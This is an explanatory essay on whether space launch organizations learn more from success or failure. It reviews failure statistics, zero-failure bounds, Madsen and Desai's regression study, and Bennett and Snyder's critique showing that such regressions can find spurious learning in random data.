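# Learning from success and failure in space launch programmes, and what it means for AI model launches

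## Why rocket launches are used to study learning from success and failure

Organizational learning is how an organization changes the way it works as it gains experience. Researchers disagree about whether organizations learn more from success or from failure, and orbital rocket launches have become a standard setting for testing this. For example, an organization that has made twenty successful launches might have learned something from each of them, or nothing from any. The same question applies to anyone who repeats a risky act that usually goes well, which now includes companies releasing AI models.

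The background to the dispute is the experience curve, the observation that performance improves with repetition. Theodore Paul Wright, an American aircraft engineer, quantified it in 1936. In its usual form, the cost of the nth unit is the cost of the first multiplied by n^(−b), where b is a constant for each product. Each doubling of total output then cuts the unit cost by the same percentage, so the gains come fast at first and slow down later. Reliability often improves in a similar way. But the curve is based only on the number of repetitions, whether they succeed or fail, so it doesn't show what drives the improvement.

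One view is that launch programmes improve through success. A crew that fuels, checks and flies a rocket twenty times without loss keeps the procedures that worked and follows them more consistently. Another view is that programmes improve through failure, because a good launch gives nobody a reason to look for problems. Engineers search for causes after a failure, when an investigation has money and authority, and on this view their fixes bring the failure rate down. A statistical study of launches from 1957 to 2004 supported the second view, though its method has since drawn a serious objection.

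Success may even do harm. In *Lessons Learned and Murphy's Corollary*, Meier (2015) told an audience of test pilots that when a decision to go ahead ends well, it looks afterwards like a good decision. After a long run of these, the criteria seem stricter than necessary, and standards drift down. Meier test-flies hang gliders for a manufacturer, and his main evidence is his own record. He landed on a particular hilltop some fifteen hundred times over more than fifteen years, then crashed there. He could find no mistake in his approach, and concluded that the decision to land there had been a bad one every time. He had noticed the turbulence before and had watched other pilots crash, but had blamed their poor technique. This is one man's account, so it shows that the process can happen but not how common it is.

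### What launch records offer, and their limits

Rocket launches and their failures have been counted, whereas most organizations could not say how many times they have attempted a given task or how many of those attempts failed. *Satellite statistics*, a running tally on Jonathan's Space Pages by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, had reached 7,390 orbital attempts by late September 2026, of which 403 did not get to orbit. It is hard for an operator to pass off an explosion as a success. Failures also usually lead to an investigation, so many of them have a recorded cause.

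A launch failure is an orbital launch that does not deliver its payload as planned. A partial failure is a launch failure that delivers the payload damaged or to the wrong orbit. A success run is a series of attempts with no recorded failure between them. An anomaly is behaviour not expected from the system's design, whether or not harm followed. A near miss is an event that ended well but would have been a failure with slightly different luck.

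Whether a near miss counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the count. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, applies a strict standard. Under its draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, an operator should score a harmless anomaly as a failure if the same anomaly would probably have endangered the public on another mission of the same vehicle, such as one with a heavier payload or a different heading.

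The record is also thin for some individual rockets, despite the large total. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) catalogues 795 US orbital launches from 1980 to 2015. The space shuttle accounts for 135 of them, but the Taurus rocket flew only nine times and Antares five. "Most rockets are experiments," the Stanford risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell said in BuzzFeed News' *The Odds Of The Next Rocket Failure Are Not Small*. A handful of launches is far less testing than other machines get.

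Rockets also change often. The FAA advises operators to discount or discard past flights after a major change, such as a much larger stage or a new type of propulsion, and it counts the move from the first version of SpaceX's Falcon 9 to version 1.1 as such a change. When Go and colleagues plotted failures over the 36 years they studied, failures caused by design and by faulty work both accumulated at a roughly constant rate, with no obvious sign of improvement. They suspected that continual updates had made each family of rockets a series of dissimilar machines. If so, the constant rate is poor evidence for or against learning.

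Failures also cluster in a rocket's first flights. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, studied new or heavily modified rockets from US developers who already had at least five successes. Of 151 first and second flights, 15 failed (10%). After about the tenth flight, the failures looked roughly random. New operators do much worse. In the FAA's data, 19 of their 67 first and second flights failed (28%), and in the least experienced group, 10 of 14 failed. An older count, Seradata's *Maiden flights are becoming more reliable*, found that half of all brand-new rockets since 1990 had failed on their first flight and 30% on their second, though only three in ten maiden flights since 2000 had failed.

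Regulators have had trouble turning this pattern into a rule. In 2000 the FAA proposed a fixed failure probability of 31% for each of a rocket's first fifteen flights and 10% for each of the next fifteen. A later FAA guide calls this method rigid. The Space Review, an online magazine, has also pointed out that first flights in the early Space Age are a poor guide to new rockets today, because almost nobody then knew how to build a rocket.

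Failures often come early in a rocket's life, which complicates any comparison between learning from success and learning from failure. Young rockets tend to improve as engineers remove the early defects, so some of the improvement that follows a failure may be due to the rocket's age rather than the failure.

### How often launches fail, and why

The worldwide failure rate has fallen, but by how much depends on the source. *51 Years of Space Launches and Failures* (2009), an Aerospace Corporation paper, reports 419 failures by the end of 2008. Jonathan McDowell's site, Jonathan's Space Pages, lists fewer for the whole period to September 2026, most likely because it counts only launches that never reached orbit.

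Sources also differ on the number of failures in 2024. Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* (2025) lists eight in 259 attempts, while Jonathan's Space Pages lists five in 263. Slingshot left out four test flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, which would explain the difference in attempts. Its three extra failures are probably the launches of a Long March 2C, the first Ariane 62 and a Falcon 9, which reached the wrong orbits. The table below also includes a count for 2015 from Scientific American's *Rocket Launches Are Actually Surprisingly Successful*.

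| Period | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–2008, world | 4,936 | 419 | 8.5% | *51 Years of Space Launches and Failures* |
| 1980–2015, US only | 795 | 52 | 6.5% | Go and colleagues |
| 2015, world | 86 | 5 | 5.8% | Scientific American |
| 2024, world | 259 | 8 | 3.1% | Slingshot Aerospace |
| 2025, world | 329 | 8 | 2.4% | Jonathan's Space Pages |
| 2026 to late September, world | 226 | 6 | 2.7% | Jonathan's Space Pages |

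The last column depends partly on which rockets flew most, so it is not a learning curve for the industry. According to Aviation Week's *Global Orbital Launch Rate Jumped 25% In 2025* (2026), the Falcon 9 made 165 flights in 2025, half of the world total. US rockets failed to reach orbit in 2 of 181 attempts (about 1%), and all other rockets in 6 of 148 (about 4%). A mature rocket that flies this often lowers the average failure rate regardless of what other operators have learned. The mix of rockets also affects the earlier figures. In *51 Years of Space Launches and Failures*, rockets that entered service from 1998 onwards failed in 18 of 193 launches, slightly more often than the generation that began in 1957. Many of these newer designs were still making their risky first flights.

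Go and colleagues attributed 48% of the 52 US failures to process errors, meaning mistakes in manufacturing, assembly, inspection, repair or software. Design errors caused 35%, weather caused 6%, and the rest had no known cause. In 46% of cases the failure appeared in the propulsion system, but it had often started elsewhere. Of 23 failures that appeared in an engine or motor, only ten began there, while nine began in the tanks and lines that feed it. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in a NASA study of past failures, found that the main root causes were faulty human interactions rather than unreliable components. In 2024, the Japanese rocket KAIROS destroyed itself five seconds into its first flight because engineers had set the limits on its safety system too tightly.

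All rockets of a given type share a design, so a successful flight gives the operator some evidence that the design is sound. It gives much weaker evidence about process faults, such as a bad weld on the next rocket.

### What a success run can rule out

Some of what a success run shows is plain arithmetic, and does not depend on whether anyone in the organization has learned anything. Suppose that each launch fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

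(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the general version of this bound for small drug trials in which no patient comes to harm. The bound is close to 3/n for n patients, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 cases.

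For 20 successful launches, the bound is 13.9%, or about one in seven. For 24, the number of flights the space shuttle completed before the Challenger accident, it is 11.7%. The shuttle then flew 87 successful missions between Challenger and the loss of Columbia, for which the bound is 3.4%. For 300 successful flights, roughly the length of the Falcon 9's run before July 2024, it is 1.0%.

These figures are upper bounds on the failure rate, not estimates of it. A rocket with a true failure probability of 11.7% would still complete 24 flights without loss one time in twenty, but above that rate such a run becomes implausible. The best estimate is usually far lower and depends on the prior, which is what one believed about the rocket before the run began. With the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that appears in the FAA's guidance, 24 flights without loss give an expected failure rate of 2.0%,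 compared with 3.8% under a prior that treats every rate as equally likely.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to both habits. Priors that claim to contain no information can conflict with one another, as they do here, and a cautious upper bound can backfire when used in a later decision. They advise using everything one knows. After ten clean flights, the upper bound on a rocket's failure probability is still 26%, while Cross and Vesely, who start from the record of earlier rockets, estimate 1.3%. Both figures can be right, since the 26% is an upper bound and not a best estimate, but the reliability of the lower figure depends on how closely the new rocket resembles the earlier ones.

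How often the operator plans to repeat the act also matters. Meier points out that someone who makes eighteen decisions, each with a 99% chance of success, has a 17% chance of at least one failure, about the same as in one round of Russian roulette. His own 1,500 landings without a crash put the upper bound on his risk at 0.2% per landing. He made about a hundred landings a year, so a 0.2% risk on each would mean an 18% chance of at least one crash per year.

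According to BuzzFeed News, Paté-Cornell thinks the odds of a rocket failing rise with each launch until one fails. If this means the chance of at least one failure in a series of launches, it is the same calculation as Meier's. It is a much stronger claim if it means the chance that the next launch fails, and it then conflicts with the estimates of Cross and Vesely, which fall with every successful flight.

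The formula cannot settle the question because it assumes that the attempts are identical and independent and that somebody sees every failure. If the attempts are identical, the failure probability cannot fall through learning or rise through slipping standards. If it does change, the bound still applies to its average over the run, but the next launch may be more or less likely to fail than that average. Attempts are not independent when several rockets share a bad batch of parts, or when a crew takes less care because the last flight went well.

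In medicine, too, a record of zero failures is reliable only if someone would have seen every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review drug trials, advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm before trusting a report of zero events. A rocket explosion is easy to see, but damage that a vehicle survives may or may not count as a failure, depending on the scoring. Go and colleagues did not count shuttle flights that returned with damaged heat-shield tiles as failures, though the FAA's stricter test might count some of them. Counting one of 24 clean flights as a failure raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 11.7% to 18.3%.

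## The study of orbital launches from 1957 to 2004

The upper bound for a clean run assumes that a rocket's failure probability never changes, so it cannot show whether anyone is learning. Management researchers Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University and Vinit Desai of the University of Colorado Denver dropped that assumption in *Failing to Learn* (2010). They counted each launch organization's past successes and failures separately, and estimated how each count affected the chance that its next launch would fail.

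The data run from the launch of Sputnik 1 on 4 October 1957 to March 2004. They cover 4,663 launch attempts by 36 organizations in nine countries, according to Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate failure part 1* (2012), a blog post that quotes the paper at length. The organizations include government space programmes and commercial companies. The number of failures is 426 in strategy+business' summary of the paper, *Making the Most of Failure*, and 443 in the blog post. Either figure means that between 9% and 10% of launches failed, an average of only about 12 failures per organization over up to 46 years. The evidence on failure is therefore much thinner than the total number of launches suggests.

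### How the method separates success from failure

Madsen and Desai used logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes with two possible values. It estimates how the odds of an event change with several quantities at once. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 10% chance of failure means odds of 1 to 9.

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, wrote out the general model behind this and several similar studies. In its logistic form it is:

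ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × S + c × F + controls

Here p is the probability that the next launch fails. S is the organization's success experience, meaning its number of past successes, and F is its failure experience. The controls are other factors that might affect the outcome. The analyst finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the record. A negative c means that launches become safer as past failures add up, and a negative b means the same for past successes.

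Suppose, for illustration, that c is −0.05. Each past failure then multiplies the odds of another failure by about 0.95. If nothing else changed, an organization with a 10% chance of failure would have a 9.6% chance after one failure and a 6.3% chance after ten. Bennett and Snyder argue that regressions of this kind can appear to show learning even in random data. Their objection applies to all the conclusions Madsen and Desai drew from their regressions.

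### What Madsen and Desai found

Experience of failure made an organization's later failures less likely, but experience of success had no clear effect. Madsen and Desai wrote in their discussion section, reproduced by Winnipeg Agilist, that the coefficients for success experience were "indistinguishable from zero" in the full versions of the model. Organizations also improved after watching others fail, but the study found no significant learning from watching others succeed.

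Madsen and Desai define learning as a change in an organization's performance relative to its own earlier performance, a point popular accounts have often missed. For example, strategy+business reported that organizations with past failures went on to fail less than organizations with none, a reading Madsen and Desai explicitly reject. If one organization's failure rate drops from 20% to 17% after an accident, while another's stays at 5% throughout a run of successes, only the first has learned by their definition. A customer with a satellite to launch should still choose the second.

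The comparison is also between one additional failure and one additional success, and successes outnumbered failures by about ten to one in these data. If each success taught a tenth as much as each failure, successes and failures would have contributed about equally to the industry's overall improvement. An effect that small might be hard to distinguish from zero, and a coefficient indistinguishable from zero does not prove that successes taught nothing.

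A zero coefficient also doesn't show that success does harm. Winnipeg Agilist took from the paper that success breeds complacency, and strategy+business suggested that successful organizations may become complacent and more prone to mishaps. But if complacency dominated, each success would raise the odds of a later failure, and b would be positive. Practice may have made launches safer while complacency made them riskier, so that the two roughly cancelled out, or neither may have had much effect. The regression can't distinguish between these possibilities because b would be close to zero in both cases.

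The model's outcome is whether a launch failed, so the result concerns only reliability. An organization might learn from routine launches how to fly more cheaply or with fewer staff, but b would not measure that. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-By-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, allows for the possibility that past launches lower an organization's costs as well as improve its rockets' reliability.

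How much an organization learned also depended on its prior experience and on the size of the failure. Organizations learned more from large failures than from small ones, which fits other research on accidents. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, a 2018 review of the field by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, cites an earlier study by Madsen in which costlier accidents and those with more injuries did more to reduce later accidents. It also cites work by Desai in which accidents with more press coverage had a stronger effect and led companies to spend more on prevention, such as new railway track.

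Dahlin and colleagues offer two reasons why organizations might learn more from highly visible accidents. More information about the causes may be available, or outside attention may give the organization a stronger motive to act. Studying small failures harder will not help much if they contain little information, but if the problem is that nobody is under pressure to study them, an organization could learn a good deal more from them with little extra effort.

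### How long the knowledge lasts

Madsen and Desai added a term to the model to measure knowledge depreciation, the rate at which the benefit of past experience fades. In the usual form of such a term, a launch from t years ago counts as r^t of a launch today, where r is the share of knowledge that survives a year. strategy+business reports their estimates as 89% a year for knowledge from failure and 34% for knowledge from success.

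The half-life is the time it takes for half the benefit to disappear, and it follows from the yearly figure:

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(r)

This gives 5.9 years for knowledge from failure and 0.64 years, or just under eight months, for knowledge from success. The gap widens quickly after that.

| Time since the launch | Left of knowledge from failure | Left of knowledge from success |
|---|---|---|
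| 1 year | 89% | 34% |
| 2 years | 79% | 12% |
| 3 years | 70% | 4% |
| 5 years | 56% | 0.5% |
| 10 years | 31% | 0.002% |

These rates also limit how much success experience an organization can build up. An organization with 20 successful launches every year would have 20 successes' worth of experience after the first year, 26.8 after the second, because only 34% of the first year's benefit remains, and 29.1 after the third. The total would never pass about 30, so twenty years of successes would leave it with barely more usable success experience than three. Failure experience builds up for much longer. An organization with one failure a year would have about six failures' worth after a decade and would level off at about nine.

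The 34% figure is less reliable than the 89% figure, though. If success experience has no effect on later launches, there is no benefit to fade, so any rate of fading fits the data equally well. The estimate may come from a simpler version of the model in which success did have a measurable effect, but the full models could not detect that effect.

It is also unclear whether the term measures forgetting. The analyst sees only that old launches predict new ones less well than recent launches do. People may have forgotten or left, but the organization may also have replaced the rocket, so that what it once knew no longer applies. Dahlin and colleagues mention another possibility, from research in which recent accidents reduced later ones more than older accidents did. An organization may pay attention to a failure for a while and then turn to other goals, so that the lesson is still available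 but nobody acts on it.

### Why a failure might teach more than a success

Madsen and Desai think the difference lies in what people do after each kind of launch. After a failure, people document the causes of the fault, try to establish who was accountable, and want to fix it. This puts the lesson into a form the organization can use later. In a 2010 University of Colorado Denver press release, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, Desai added that searching for solutions puts executives in a more open frame of mind. He pointed out that little investigation followed when the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulating foam in 2002 but returned, whereas a similar loss of foam that destroyed Columbia led to a major inquiry.

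A distinction in the wider research literature may help explain the different retention rates. Dahlin and colleagues separate learning by doing, which is mostly automatic and hard to put into words, from analytical learning, in which people study an event and deliberately change their routines. A launch crew that improves through practice is learning by doing, and its skill is likely to fade when the crew breaks up or stops flying. An accident investigation is analytical, and it produces a report that new staff can read.

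Some lessons from failure may keep helping for years even if nobody remembers them. Once engineers have redesigned a faulty valve, every later rocket has the better valve, including those built by people who never heard of the accident. This works better for design faults than for mistakes in assembly or inspection, where the remedy is usually a procedure that people have to keep following. These process errors outnumbered design faults in the US record that Go and colleagues studied.

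Statistics alone would also lead managers to learn more from failure, because most launches with flawed procedures succeed anyway. Dahlin and colleagues call it a "spurious success" when a flawed process happens to end well. Suppose that a launch organization with sound procedures fails 5% of the time and one with flawed procedures fails 15% of the time, and that managers think their own procedures are equally likely to be sound or flawed. After a successful launch, they should lower the probability that their procedures are flawed from 50% to 47%. After a failed launch, they should raise it to 75%. Even perfectly attentive managers would therefore learn far more from the failure, so the finding does not require anybody to have been complacent.

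The launch data are not enough to distinguish between these accounts. They include the date and outcome of each organization's launches, but not who investigated, what they wrote down or which parts they changed.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Part of the pattern could have arisen without any special learning from failure. About half of all launch attempts in the 1950s succeeded, according to MercatorNet, an online magazine, but the success rate reached roughly 95% by the 1970s and stayed there for decades. The industry therefore improved fastest when failures were most common, and most of its successes came later, when the failure rate was barely changing. A simple comparison of the failure rate with the running totals of failures and successes would link improvement to the failures and not to the successes, even if the early gains came from better materials and instruments.

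The early gains may have come from the failures themselves, since engineers then had many to investigate. When only one launch in twenty fails, experience of any kind has less room to improve reliability. A regression can control for the general trend and for the early failures of new designs by including the calendar year and each rocket's age, but only to the extent that these variables match how failure rates actually changed.

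Weak organizations also drop out. Among novice companies with new rockets, The Space Review put the failure rate at 57% on the second flight and 33% on the third. It attributed the improvement as much to companies that did not survive their second launch as to companies that learned from it. If the worst performers leave after one or two failures, the remaining organizations will appear to have learned from failure, even if they have not. Madsen and Desai's definition of learning removes most of this problem because it compares each organization only with its own past.

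In the press release, Desai said that airlines had also learned from failure, since older airlines have more failures behind them and fewer accidents. This comparison is weaker evidence than the launch study because older airlines also have far more successful flights behind them, so their record doesn't show whether failure or success made them safer.

### Fields in which success teaches more

Madsen and Desai found no measurable effect of learning from success, even though launch organizations have strong reasons to learn from everything they do. This suggested to them that learning from success is far from automatic. They do not claim that it is impossible, and in the press release they left open the possibility that it happens in other settings.

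It does seem to happen in heart surgery. Dahlin and colleagues describe a 2013 study by KC, Staats and Gino, which found that surgeons' own past successes improved their later results more than their own failures did, but that other surgeons' failures did help. The reviewers attribute this to people's tendency to credit their own successes to skill and blame their failures on circumstances, but do the reverse when judging others. A surgeon who thinks a patient died of bad luck has no reason to change anything, but sees a colleague's lost patient as a mistake to avoid.

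*The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* also uses logistic regression and finds a similar result for biotechnology firms. Success experience helped these firms more than failure experience did, and the only failures that helped were those late in development. Other firms' related failures made a firm more likely to fail, the opposite of what Madsen and Desai found for rockets. Late failures are the most expensive, and the paper advises managers to pay more attention to the cheaper ones.

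These results may differ from those of the launch study because organisations learn most from a failure when somebody finds out why it happened. An exploded rocket leaves telemetry, and a formal inquiry usually follows. The cause of a patient's death or a drug's failure can be much harder to establish, and the people closest to it may not want to look. If so, the launch industry is well suited to learning from failure, and its results should apply best to fields that investigate failures as thoroughly. This is a conjecture, because the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the quality of the investigation.

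The effects of success and failure may also be hard to separate. In *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience*, both success and recovery from trouble helped firms to survive, but only after a firm had built up a certain amount of either. Each also made the other more useful, apparently because contrasting experiences are more informative than similar ones. A model that only adds up successes and failures, without an interaction between them, would miss this effect. Madsen and Desai examined such interactions, and their finding that prior experience affects what an organization learns is consistent with this result.

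### What the authors advise

Desai advised organizations to analyse small failures and near misses instead of waiting for a major failure, and Morgan, in *Learning From Failed Attempts*, a short article from Brigham Young University, reports that Madsen gave similar advice. Neither researcher recommends failing on purpose. Their advice is slightly at odds with their finding that organizations learn little from small failures and near misses. But the finding describes what launch organizations had done up to 2004, and the advice is about what they could do with more effort.

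Research on banking gives some support for this. Dahlin and colleagues describe a study in which banks that nearly failed affected learning more than banks that did fail. A failed bank disappears and people forget about it, whereas one that recovers remains as an example of both the trouble and the remedy. But a damaged seal on a rocket that still reached orbit is harder to notice than a bank in distress, so an organization can learn from near misses only if someone records them.

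Madsen and Desai also advise leaders not to stigmatize the people involved in a failure. This may well be good advice, but it is based on earlier research, in which members of non-punitive organizations reported more errors and had fewer serious failures. It does not follow from the regression, which did not compare punitive organizations with lenient ones. The advice is also in some tension with Madsen and Desai's own explanation, in which the wish to assign accountability is one reason people write the lessons down. The advice and the explanation are compatible if an inquiry can establish who made a decision without punishing them for it.

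### How the pace of launches affects learning

If experience fades with time, the interval between launches should matter as well as their number. An organization that retains 34% of its success knowledge over a year would keep 91% of it between monthly launches, but only 58% between launches six months apart. This supports launching often, but a crew that launches every few weeks may have no time to study the previous launch. Dahlin and colleagues cite a medical study that suggests this time is valuable. Trainee doctors with more freedom to plan their own work reduced their errors more, apparently because they could stop to reflect on them.

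Desai and Madsen (2022), in *Take Your Time*, tested both ideas on orbital launches from 1957 to 2017. They argued that repeating an activity faster generally improves learning, but that a slower pace is better when the activity is new or complex, or when the organization has recently failed. The data broadly supported these claims. An organization might therefore do well to fly a familiar rocket as often as it can but take its time over the early flights of a new one.

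The general benefit of a fast pace is hard to interpret, because reliability also affects pace. A reliable rocket attracts customers and spends little time grounded, so it flies often. Some of the link between frequent launches and good results could therefore exist because good results lead to more launches.

The finding about recent failures is more convincing on this point. Organizations can return to flight quickly when the fault is obvious and easy to fix, and the next launch should be safest in those same cases. This would make a fast return look good in the data, yet Desai and Madsen found an advantage for a slower one. However, the organizations that waited longer may simply have been better funded, and able to afford both the delay and a more thorough repair.

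The 2022 study has the same two authors as the earlier one, and its data include the entire period already analysed, so it is not an independent check. It does refine the explanation of how organizations learn from failure. If the benefit came only from the shock of failing, waiting before the next launch would not help. An advantage from waiting makes more sense if the learning happens during the investigation, which takes time.

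## The objection that the method finds learning in random data

Madsen and Desai's evidence that launch organizations learn mainly from failure comes from a regression on running totals of each organization's past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder ran this kind of regression on randomly generated outcomes that contained no learning, and still got strong evidence of learning from failure. They list the launch study among the papers that use this model, along with studies of railways, airlines and heart surgeons.

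Bennett and Snyder began with a disagreement in the research. Statistical studies mostly found that organizations learn from failure, while researchers who interviewed managers or watched staff at work found that they rarely do. The management scholar Amy Edmondson, whom Bennett and Snyder quote, asked executives what share of their organization's failures deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but admitted that their organizations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Edmondson concluded that many failures therefore go unreported and their lessons are lost.

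In 2026 the paper won the Best Paper Award from Strategy Science, the journal that had published it. In its announcement, the journal described a "fundamental methodological flaw" in a widely used model, which might also affect research on how companies learn from mergers and alliances (Strategy Science, 2026). The award committee judged the interviews and fieldwork more informative than the large statistical studies, unless the statisticians adopt the paper's remedies. Bennett and Snyder are more cautious about what they have shown, and the award adds no new test of the launch data.

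### Why risk seems to rise between failures

Bennett and Snyder call one of the two faults they found the induced slope. It can be seen in an invented record of ten launches:

| Launch | Outcome | Earlier successes | Earlier failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Success | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Success | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Failure | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Success | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | Success | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | Failure | 5 | 1 |
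| 8 | Success | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | Success | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | Success | 7 | 2 |

We can now group the launches by the number of earlier failures. Launches 1 to 4 had none, launches 5 to 7 had one, and launches 8 to 10 had two. In each completed group, every launch succeeds except the last. This is true of any record, because each failure ends one group and starts the next.

Within a group, the number of earlier successes goes up by one with each launch, so the failure always comes when that number is highest. A straight line fitted to the group therefore slopes upwards. In the example, the apparent risk of failure rises by 30 percentage points per success in the first group and by 50 in the second. The third group has no failure yet, so its line is flat. Any average of these lines slopes upwards, so past successes appear to make the next launch more likely to fail.

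If the predicted risk rose with every success and never fell, it would be far too high by the end of the record. The only other variable in the model is the number of past failures, so the best fit offsets the rise with a large negative coefficient on that number. An ordinary linear regression on the ten launches adds 29 percentage points of risk for each past success and subtracts 76 for each past failure. With the success count alone, the same regression gives less than two points per success.

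The artefact also makes failures look much more instructive than successes. When one launch in ten fails, successes accumulate nine times as fast as failures, so each failure has to lower the predicted risk about nine times as much as each success raises it. The same pattern appears in Bennett and Snyder's placebo version of a hospital record, where about 84 simulated patients survived for each one who died and the failure coefficient was 87 times as large as the success coefficient.

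The upward slope is certain only if the model gives each group its own baseline risk. With a single coefficient for the number of failures, the slope is usually upward, but not always. For example, a programme that fails on its first three launches and succeeds on the next seven gets a slightly negative success coefficient, so successes appear to help a little. This matters for launches because failures often come early in a rocket's life.

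### Why the usual significance tests mislead

Bennett and Snyder's other objection is that running totals break the tests researchers use to decide whether a coefficient could be due to chance. Let n be the number of launches so far and p the long-run failure rate. Let z be the number of failures above or below what one would expect by then. The two running totals are:

F = pn + z and S = (1 − p)n − z

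If the outcomes are random, z is a random walk. It goes up a little after each failure and down a little after each success, and it has no tendency to return to zero. At a failure rate of 10%, its typical size is about 3 after 100 launches and about 30 after 10,000. Putting these totals into the part of the model that contains experience gives:

bS + cF = n[b(1 − p) + cp] + (c − b)z

The regression on successes and failures is therefore a regression on a steady trend and a random walk. The usual test divides a coefficient by its standard error to get a t-statistic, which should fall between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of samples if the true effect is zero. But the 1.96 rule assumes that the effects of random shocks fade over time, and in a random walk they are permanent. Econometricians call this the unit root problem. Bennett and Snyder compare using the rule here to looking up a Fahrenheit temperature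 on a Celsius chart.

The outcome of the next launch is also the next step in z, so the regression tests whether z tends to fall after it has been high. In a finite record of random outcomes, z usually seems to do this. A stretch counts as bad only relative to the record's own average, and better stretches elsewhere must balance it, so outcomes appear to improve after failures pile up. This makes c − b negative, which looks like learning from failure.

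Researchers have long known how to test for this problem. Bennett and Snyder applied one such test, the Dickey-Fuller test, to their simulated running totals of successes and failures. To rule out a random walk at the 5% level, the test value must be below −2.86. The values were −0.14 for successes and −0.09 for failures, both far above the cut-off, so the test could not rule out a random walk.

### What the placebo tests showed

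Each of Bennett and Snyder's placebo data sets had 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure. In the one they describe in detail, six attempts failed. The number of past successes had no effect when it was the only variable. When the model included both past successes and past failures, each past failure appeared to cut the risk by 3.1 percentage points, and the result was statistically significant. The true risk was 1% throughout, so no failure could have reduced it by that much.

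They then repeated the exercise on 1,000 such data sets. The usual test should have found a false effect in about 5% of them. Bennett and Snyder say in one passage that the share was close to half, and in another that most of the t-statistics fell outside the usual limits. The exact rate is unclear, but it is many times the expected 5%.

Collecting more data did not help, since the false t-statistics were about the same size in larger samples. If anything, a higher failure rate made them larger. Replacing the success total with the organization's age or its total number of attempts, as some studies do, did not help either.

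Bennett and Snyder also tried the method on real data from the US register of liver transplants, defining failure as death within a day of the operation. They fitted the disputed model to 41,704 operations at 99 transplant centres. Each earlier death at a centre appeared to reduce the risk of another by 0.17 percentage points, a highly significant result. They then replaced the real outcomes with random ones and fitted the model again. The apparent reduction was 0.35 points, about twice as large.

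The right comparison for the first figure is the placebo figure, not zero. On that comparison, deaths in the real record were slightly more likely to follow deaths than they would be by chance, although a researcher who saw only the first figure would conclude that the centres had learned from their failures. The artefact appears even though the models included the calendar year, the centre and, in some versions, the patient's condition, so these common controls are not enough to remove it.

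### The sliding-window remedy

Bennett and Snyder's alternative is to count only the failures among an organization's last few attempts:

risk at the next attempt = a + c × (failures in the last k attempts) + controls

The window always has the same length, so the count cannot drift like a running total. Leaving out the success count removes the induced slope. In a simulation using random data with a 10% failure rate, a window of five attempts gave an average effect of zero, as it should. In a second simulation, where each failure in the last five attempts reduced the risk by one percentage point, the method recovered that figure on average.

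They then applied the method to 111,619 liver transplants at 154 centres between 1989 and 2011, using a window of one operation. If the previous patient had died within a day of the transplant, the next patient's risk of death was 0.74 percentage points higher. This is an increase of roughly two-thirds over the average risk of about 1.1%, but the 95% interval is wide, running from almost zero to about 1.5 points. When they looked at each of the previous ten transplants separately, only the most recent was associated with the outcome.

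This means that Bennett and Snyder found no sign of rapid learning from failure in these data. It is not good evidence that one death causes the next, because a centre may have been short of staff for a few weeks or received a series of unusually sick patients whose condition the records only partly describe.

Avgerinos, Fragkos and Gokpinar (2019), in *The effect of failure on performance over time*, studied 4,306 heart operations at a large European hospital over five years. They measured performance by how soon patients could go home. After a patient's death, performance on later operations got worse in the short term but improved in the long term. The short-term harm was smaller in teams whose members knew one another well. A test that looks only at the next operation would find the harm and miss the slower improvement.

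The same limitation would be serious for launches, because the benefit of a redesigned part lasts. With a window of five launches, the sixth flight after the redesign would count as having no recent failure, even though it still uses the improved part. A longer window would capture more of this benefit, but a window covering the rocket's whole history would be a running total again.

### How far the objection reaches the launch study

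Bennett and Snyder did not rerun the launch study. They write that their result does not necessarily refute any of the studies they list, because each differs from the basic model in ways that may weaken the faults. They also say the result does not show that learning from failure is absent.

The launch study still looks vulnerable to this objection. It uses the two totals to predict the same kind of outcome, and its sample size doesn't help, because the artefact does not shrink in larger samples. Launches also failed about nine times as often as the simulated attempts, which should not make the false effect any smaller. Madsen and Desai used logistic regression while the simulations used linear regression, but this is unlikely to remove the problem, because each group of launches ends in a failure whichever regression is used.

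Madsen and Desai allowed experience to fade, which may have protected their study, because the unit root problem goes away if old outcomes eventually stop counting. Only 34% of success experience survived each year, so the success total mostly reflects the past year's launches, much like a sliding window. However, they estimated the rates of fading from the same launches, so a chance pattern could have affected the rates as well as the coefficients.

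The induced slope is less of a problem for the finding that organizations also learned from other organizations' failures. Another organization's failure does not end a group in an organization's own record, so the pattern in the table above need not appear. The unit root problem could still exaggerate the finding's statistical significance.

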